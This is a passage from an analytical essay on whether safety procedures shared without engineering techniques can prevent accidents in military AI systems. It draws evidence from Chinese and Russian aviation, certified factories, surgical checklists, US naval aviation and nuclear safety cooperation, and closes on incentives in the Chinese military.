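Russia remained a member of ICAO, and its airlines could keep a hazard register without Boeing's permission. But some maintenance procedures depend on information that only the manufacturer has. When the FAA discovers a dangerous fault, it publishes an order telling operators which part to inspect and by what date. The order often refers to the manufacturer's bulletin for how to do the inspection. A Russian mechanic can read the order online but may not have a current copy of the bulletin.

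The Nordwind pilot's account of unrecorded fuel leaks suggests that procedures can decay too. If an airline can't get a part, a written report of the fault becomes a reason to ground the aircraft, so managers may prefer that the fault go unrecorded. Losing the technique can therefore weaken the procedure that was supposed to work without it.

The total number of accidents in Russia is weak evidence about either effect. In July 2025 an Antonov An-24 crashed in the Russian Far East, killing all 48 people on board. The aircraft was nearly 50 years old and Soviet-built, so Boeing and Airbus had never supported it. In December 2024 a jet belonging to Azerbaijan Airlines, which had normal access to parts, crashed in Kazakhstan after coming under fire in Russian airspace, killing 38. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near it.

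The war has also brought jamming of satellite navigation, which makes it harder for crews to know where they are, however well mechanics maintain the aircraft. Sanctions have kept airlines from replacing old jets with new Western ones, so the fleet is ageing while it lacks support. The loss of support is also incomplete, because airlines have obtained parts through other countries and from grounded aircraft. A fairer test would compare Russian Airbus A320s with fully supported A320s of a similar age that Turkish or Kazakh airlines fly through the same jammed airspace.

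Even that comparison might take years, because airline accidents are rare. Worldwide, the rate rose 37 percent in one year, from 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, according to Airline Ratings' *Aviation Safety Needs Renewed Focus* (2025). If a country with a million departures a year normally had two accidents, and losing technical support doubled the risk, it would expect four. By the usual formula for rare events, it would still have about a 24 percent chance of two or fewer. A year with few accidents in Russia would therefore be poor evidence that procedures are enough, and a year with many would not prove that they aren't. Faults found by mechanics and delays to repairs would give an earlier signal, if airlines recorded them honestly.

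### How airlines differ from military AI

China's regulator had strong reasons to accept American advice. The FAA could have barred Chinese airlines from landing in the United States and pressed American carriers not to form partnerships with unsafe ones. Aircraft manufacturers also had a motive to help, because crashes would have put their sales at risk. Boeing estimated in 2007 that China would need 3,380 large aircraft over twenty years, a figure cited by the US trade commission (USITC 2008). Rival militaries have no landing rights to withhold from each other, and American companies can't expect to sell AI systems such as image classifiers to the Chinese navy.

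An airliner crash is also very hard to hide. China has never publicly explained the loss of flight 5735, but the crash was public knowledge within hours. A military can hide the loss of an uncrewed boat from its own citizens, and even more easily from the state that supplied the safety procedure. Foreign inspections also make safety problems in aviation harder to conceal. Yang allowed foreign investigators to visit Chinese crash sites, and let the airlines' trade association audit Chinese carriers and publish the results. Ding's private groups similarly depend on companies being willing to show their faults to competitors, because all of them suffer when one fails, but rival navies lack that shared interest.

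Safety lessons also stay useful longer in aviation than in military AI. Airlines fly the same model of aircraft for decades, so a fault that mechanics find in Guangzhou may well exist in Chicago, and the same correction will probably work in both places. A correction to one navy's classifier may not work on another's, and may stop working when the classifier is next retrained. Ding adds that the dangers of AI are less well defined than those of a nuclear plant or an aircraft, and that no AI accident has yet caused the severe loss of life that led other industries to organize.

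Yang could delay an airliner's delivery because passengers could wait or take the train. But a defence ministry that held back its patrol boats until the crews were ready would have to accept that its rival might not do the same.

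## Whether procedures without techniques prevent accidents

Yang Yuanyuan could slow the growth of China's airlines without knowing why each accident happened. A military could restrict its AI systems in the same way, but other parts of accident prevention depend on engineering knowledge. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, helps separate the two.

### A model of hazard control

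An organization controls a hazard when someone finds it, someone deals with it and the solution stays in place. Engineers can deal with a hazard by fixing it, or an official can limit the system's use so that the hazard rarely arises:

Share of hazards controlled = find × [fix + (1 − fix) × restrict] × keep

*Find* is the chance that the organization discovers a hazard, and *fix* is the chance that its engineers can then correct it. *Restrict* is the chance that an unfixed hazard leads to limits on use. *Keep* is the chance that the correction or limit still works when needed.

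| Case | Find | Fix | Restrict | Keep | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 12% |
| Better techniques only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 24% |
| Better procedures only | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Better procedures and limits on use | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 44% |
| The same, but few hazards found | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 13% |

Requiring a log of every near miss raises the chance of finding hazards, and requiring a retest after each software update raises the chance that earlier fixes still work. With these numbers, the two rules together double the share of hazards controlled, with no change in the engineers' skill. Doubling the engineers' success at fixing hazards, with no change in procedures, has about the same effect.

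Among procedures shared without techniques, limits on use do the most to prevent accidents. For example, an official might forbid a patrol boat from patrolling in rough water until engineers have improved its classifier. Officials need no new technique to refuse or limit use, but they need the authority to do so.

Better procedures reduce the share of hazards left uncontrolled from 88 to 75 percent. If every hazard is equally likely to cause an accident, this would cut accidents by about 15 percent. Adding limits on use would bring the cut to about 36 percent.

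Nearly all of this gain disappears if the organization finds only a fifth of its hazards. That could easily happen with machine learning, since a team with no good test for unfamiliar inputs may never learn that rough water causes errors in its classifier. The team can't write a specific limit for a hazard it hasn't found, but a general limit, such as keeping the boat 200 metres from every vessel, does protect against undiscovered hazards. The model leaves out general limits. It also assumes that limits last as long as engineering corrections, although a commander can lift a limit by radio in an emergency more easily than undo a redesign.

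No study has measured these chances for a military AI system, but researchers have measured what happened to injuries and deaths after factories and hospitals adopted safety procedures.

### Certified factories

OHSAS 18001 was a widely used standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for the current international standard, ISO 45001. It required companies to run certain processes but let them choose their equipment. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied whether certified American workplaces were safer. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, the British standards body, which sells certification.

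Companies that seek a safety certificate tend to have fewer injuries already, so simply comparing certified and uncertified companies would overstate the standard's benefit. The researchers therefore matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. For example, if injuries fell from 10 a year to 7 at a certified plant and from 10 to 9 at its match, the estimated effect of certification would be two fewer injuries a year, because the certified plant would probably have had one fewer anyway.

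Measured this way, certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20 percent, and cases serious enough to move a worker to another job or restrict their duties by 24 percent. This is good evidence that an organization can prevent accidents by adopting procedures that contain no engineering. But the study only shows what procedures achieve where the matching techniques are cheap and familiar. An American factory that finds an unguarded blade can order a guard from a catalogue, but a navy can't get a correction for its classifier that way.

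The companies also volunteered for certification, and some may have improved their equipment at the same time. Matching can't fully remove that problem.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification, and more so in firms with greater complexity and "coupling", meaning that trouble in one part of the operation spreads quickly to others. Military AI systems often have both features, and the study suggests that procedures may help more in such operations. The same firms also gained in sales, labour productivity and profit, which is a problem for a state that wants to make its rival safer without strengthening it.

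### Rare and catastrophic accidents

Factory injuries are common enough for researchers to count. A state that shares its safety procedures worries more about rare accidents, such as a drone firing on its ships, and researchers know much less about whether procedures prevent those.

For *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (2012), a report for Australia's transport accident investigator, Thomas searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles. Of these, 37 met his criteria, which included a numerical measure of safety. Twenty-three of the 37 concerned ordinary workplace injuries, and 14 concerned rare, catastrophic accidents. Only one was a randomized trial, and it did not measure whether safety improved. Thomas reports that an earlier review, *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues,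 2007), found only 13 suitable studies among more than 4,000 papers.

Most of the studies with objective data on workplace injuries found some benefit, though they disagreed about which parts of a safety management system produced it. Only four used objective data from industries where a single accident could be catastrophic, and their results did not agree:

- In Europe, scores on a standard audit of safety management predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous material.
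- In the United States, a study across several industries found no real relationship between everyday safety performance and rare, severe accidents.
- In the British offshore oil and gas industry, accident rates were lower where managers were committed to safety and the company looked after workers' health.

The American result is a reason for caution about the factory studies. A company can prevent many cuts and falls without reducing its risk of an explosion, because explosions have different causes. A navy might likewise reduce injuries among the crews who launch its patrol boats without making a collision at sea any less likely.

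Thomas opens the report by saying that safety management systems do seem to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but concludes more cautiously in the discussion that even the latest research cannot adequately answer the question. The evidence fits the cautious conclusion better, since most of the favourable results concern workplace injuries. But Thomas also notes that rare accidents give researchers very little to measure, so the missing evidence does not show that the systems fail. ITF, the OECD's transport forum, also attributes the difficulty of answering the question to a lack of suitable statistics.

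Newer work has not settled the question. Several recent Australian investigations found significant problems in how aviation companies set up and used their safety management systems, and the country's accident investigator has begun studying the common deficiencies (ATSB's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*).

Hospitals have borrowed the idea of a safety management system from aviation. de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare*, compared five wealthy countries and found that only the Netherlands had a national patient safety programme explicitly modelled on such a system. Some aspects of safety in Dutch hospitals improved, but hospitals varied widely in how they carried out the programme and in their results. Most of the documents in the review described policies without testing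 them, so the evidence does not support firm conclusions about the effect.

The 2025 report behind that review, *The implementation of Safety Management Systems in healthcare*, also drew a comparison with England, where the National Health Service has given local patient safety specialists clear responsibilities. These specialists may still lack the authority or capacity to ensure safety across a whole hospital. In the model's terms, they may find hazards but be unable to restrict anything.

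### The surgical safety checklist

Surgery is a closer parallel to sharing a procedure without the technique. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a 19-item checklist that prompts surgical teams to confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and have given any antibiotics on time, but it does not teach anyone to operate.

In 2009 researchers reported on the introduction of a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent of patients, and deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. The study compared patients before and after the change, with no control group. Staff also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful regardless of the checklist. Even so, hospitals around the world adopted it quickly.

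The Canadian province of Ontario provided a larger test. From July 2010 its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three-month periods before and after each of 101 hospitals introduced one, covering more than 200,000 operations:

| Outcome | Eight hospitals, before | After | Ontario, before | After |
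|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The Ontario figures count deaths in hospital or within 30 days, and neither change was statistically significant. Earlier studies, taken together, had found that the risk of death with a checklist was 0.57 times the risk without one. A reduction that large would have lowered Ontario's death rate to about 0.40 percent, or roughly 260 fewer deaths than the hospitals recorded in the later period. The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a reduction of that size but not a modest one, since its margin of error runs from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise.

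A few outcomes did change. Fewer patients needed an unplanned second operation, but more developed blood clots in deep veins. With so many outcomes measured, some would probably have changed by chance alone.

One explanation for the weak result is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such self-reports of near-perfect use in a comment reprinted by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital where the list was mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death fell sharply among patients with completed lists and did not fall among those with incomplete ones. However, a team rushing to save a dying patient is less likely to finish the form, and Urbach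 and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the difference.

Training may matter more than the checklist itself. Almost all the Ontario hospitals made a special effort or ran an educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training before public reporting began. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. If training made the difference, a state that receives only a checklist will miss most of the benefit.

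Canadians who had helped introduce the checklist objected to the study's method and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods, and feared that its publication would harm patients. They had a stake in the checklist's success, but some evidence supports them. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that a 36.6 percent relative fall in deaths among surgical patients followed Scotland's national programme, with no similar trend among other patients. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety strategy, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

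The Ontario result is more relevant to a government that orders its armed forces to adopt a foreign procedure. The eight hospitals agreed to take part in an experiment, whereas more than a third of Ontario's hospitals started using the list in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began. But Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to begin with, perhaps because many teams already made the same checks, so a military with weaker habits might gain more than they did.

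### Standard procedures in US naval aviation

Armed forces' favourite example of procedures preventing accidents is a US Navy programme called NATOPS (Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization). In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in accidents. NATOPS, introduced in 1961, replaced squadrons' differing habits with one approved manual for each type of aircraft, and crews had to pass regular tests on it. Accident rates fell over the following decades, and naval aviators often credit the manuals.

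But the Navy had also redesigned its aircraft carriers. On the old straight decks, a pilot whose hook missed the arresting wires headed towards barriers and parked aircraft. From the 1950s, carriers had an angled landing area, so a pilot who missed could fly off the end and try again. The accident rate was already falling steeply before 1961. The Navy also reorganized its training and maintenance in those years, and newer aircraft replaced older ones. Comparing squadrons that flew only from land would remove the effect of the new decks, but not of the other changes.

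The manuals also contained much technical content, including safe speeds, operating limits and what to do when a particular engine failed. A rival could copy the rule "write one manual for each aircraft and test every pilot on it", but its own test pilots would have to work out the speeds and limits. Naval aviation therefore provides little evidence about whether procedures alone prevent accidents.

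### Process as evidence of a safe product

A ministry that has adopted safety procedures will want to count them as evidence that its weapons are safe. Engineers have argued for decades about whether procedures should count as such evidence. Under the level-of-rigour rule in MIL-STD-882E, they partly do, since the analysis and testing a team has completed affect how much risk it must record in the log.

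One argument for relying on process is that adequate testing usually takes too long. If an autonomous system must cause fewer than one fatal accident in 10,000 hours, engineers would need, by the usual rule of thumb, about 30,000 hours without a fatal accident to be 95 percent confident that it meets that standard. A major software update could force them to start again. Few programmes have the time, so evidence that careful people built and checked the system is much better than nothing. Harter and colleagues found that better procedures reduced the share of severe software defects at one company.

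In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council argued instead that following a rigorous process isn't itself evidence that a system is safe, though such a process is necessary to preserve the evidence for its safety. The committee said developers should state exactly what the software must do and then show that it does it.

The committee's objection is stronger for machine learning, because reviewers learn so little from reading the code. A navy could complete every review and still have a classifier that mistakes trawlers for warships.

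This is another reason to write shared procedures in terms of outcomes, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. A requirement to show that the boat stops for the vessel that is hardest to detect produces evidence of how the boat performs, while a requirement to hold a safety review before each deployment produces a record that a meeting took place.

Some researchers doubt that many organizational safety activities do much to prevent harm. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior". It may prevent injuries, but organizations often do it for other reasons. For instance, a risk assessment might reassure a regulator without changing what workers do. The Nimrod safety case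 was an extreme example.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed how safety staff spend their time. The staff concentrated on administration, on demonstrating safety to others and on social tasks, and found it hard in their organizations to work on physical hazards. They often could not name an objective for their work. When their advice conflicted with line managers' aims, the managers' aims came first. A receiving state could therefore copy a safety office, staff it fully and still get almost no limits on how it uses military AI.

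Close observation of this kind can show how safety work becomes detached from safety, but not how often. In the factory study, injuries fell after certification, which is evidence that it doesn't always happen. The critics also don't claim that the field has better answers ready. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) describe safety science as stagnating for lack of empirical progress, and want researchers to study how people actually work before prescribing changes.

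The same written system can also produce different results in different organizations. An expert witness told Canadian members of parliament that a safety management system works only in a mature safety culture, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. At the lowest level of maturity, people work to get around the rules. The witness's claim is plausible but hard to test, because people tend to judge a culture mature after seeing a good safety record.

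### What nuclear safety transfers required

Culture and training both involve tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines how much this knowledge mattered when the United States considered helping the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan make their nuclear weapons safer and more secure. Ding argues that such decisions depend on the technology as well as the politics that scholars usually cite, because some methods are much easier to hand over than others.

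Simple ideas were easy to share. Early permissive action links, for example, were essentially combination locks for nuclear weapons, and American officials talked about them publicly in the early 1960s. Soviet engineers who understood the idea could design their own lock without either side showing the other a warhead.

More complex safety methods are part of a weapon's design, and a written description is not enough to reproduce them. The recipient needs repeated contact with people who have done the work and can explain which tests give misleading results and which shortcuts are dangerous. That contact is risky for both sides, because the helpers may reveal secrets when they answer questions and the recipients may reveal weaknesses by asking them. In Ding's account, such transfers therefore depended on trust between technical experts, which took time to build.

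Russian and American weapons scientists had built some of that trust by the early 1990s, and their governments signed an agreement on exchanging warhead safety information in 1994. The Chinese case started well but turned out differently. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls that scientific cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. China was a latecomer and eager to learn, and American scientists were eager to resume work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted (Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). The two countries' weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended late in the decade amid American accusations of Chinese espionage.

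Civilian contacts have also declined. In 2016 the two countries jointly opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, according to NTI (2026), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries did meet at the centre for unofficial talks in July 2026.

Safety procedures are easy to share in writing, but some take a lot of experience to apply. Given the instruction "Keep an independent monitor between the classifier and the engines", competent engineers can work out the rest. Hazard analysis and safety review are harder to pass on, because analysts learn from experience which hazards a team tends to overlook, and reviewers learn which explanations to distrust.

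A written procedure is more likely to work without the techniques behind it if the receiving state would notice a mistake in applying it. A lock's designers know they have failed if it opens without the code, but a hazard review that misses the most important hazard produces a report that looks exactly like a good one. Rules about who must sign, what the boat must record and how close it may come to other vessels are therefore mostly safe to send in writing. People need experience to follow rules such as "identify all hazards" or "assess the evidence".

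The sharing state can best pass on that experience by working with the receiving state, but the proposal appeals to governments because it avoids close technical contact. The receiving state can instead build its own experience by using the procedures. The software company that Harter and colleagues studied did this over more than fourteen years, but a classifier may go through many versions in that time.

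Foreign procedures may also need changes before they suit local institutions. A collection of essays on nuclear security from NTI (2026) includes research concluding that countries cannot successfully adopt international best practices without understanding the local culture and, where necessary, adapting to it. Someone who has never worked in the Chinese navy would struggle to tell sensible changes from ones that defeat a rule's purpose.

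### Safety incentives in the Chinese military

Chinese military media have complained for years about commanders who prevent accidents by avoiding demanding training. The Chinese phrase for this is *xiaoji bao anquan*, roughly "passively preserving safety". An officer who cancels an exercise in bad weather avoids the risk of losing a boat, and his superiors may reward him for a clean record.

After all 70 people aboard the Chinese submarine 361 died during an exercise in 2003, the government dismissed the navy's commander and its political commissar. Punishing senior officers can make a military take safety seriously, but it can also encourage other officers to avoid risk by running easy exercises.

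China's leaders have tried to change this. They have campaigned against the "peace disease", their term for the habits of a force that has not fought a major war for decades, and in 2019 they introduced new rules on supervising military training. The complaints in official media are part of this effort, so they show that the leadership sees a problem but not how common it is. The campaign may also have reduced the problem.

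Avoiding difficult training works differently from limiting use, which adds so much in the model. Keeping the patrol boat out of storms during operations protects fishing crews, but a navy that also avoids storms during tests is less likely to discover that they confuse the boat's classifier. Suppose that easy training lowers the chance of finding a hazard from 0.7 to 0.4. If commanders lift all limits on use in a crisis, the navy will have controlled only about 14 percent of its hazards (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9), compared with 25 percent if it had trained in rough weather. Despite all the new procedures, 14 percent is barely better than the 12 percent at the starting point.

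Some safety procedures could make the problem worse. If a sharing state recommended annual accident targets, with commanders accountable for missing them, Chinese officers would have one more reason to stay in port. A rule requiring a minimum number of test hours in rough water, with a safety boat nearby and no penalty for hazards the crew discovers, would instead encourage them to test at sea. Commanders could still resent it, because tests in bad weather will damage some boats.

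Chinese military media have criticized units for faking training records or inflating their results. Faked records are especially harmful to a safety system because reviewers may conclude that a control works when nobody has tried it. They would also distort any data the navy later used to decide whether to relax its limits.

This failing occurs in the United States as well as China. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College reported in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015) that American army officers routinely certified that they had met requirements when they had not, partly because they could not meet them all. They cited an earlier study in which company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. A new procedure that takes three days a year would add to this overload, and some officers would falsely certify that they had followed it.

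A sharing state would therefore do better to offer a few short procedures than a complete system, and to favour those that create records automatically, such as data the boat saves whenever its monitor intervenes. Even so, if accidents in Chinese exercises became rarer, it could not easily tell from abroad whether the crews had become safer or the exercises had become easier.
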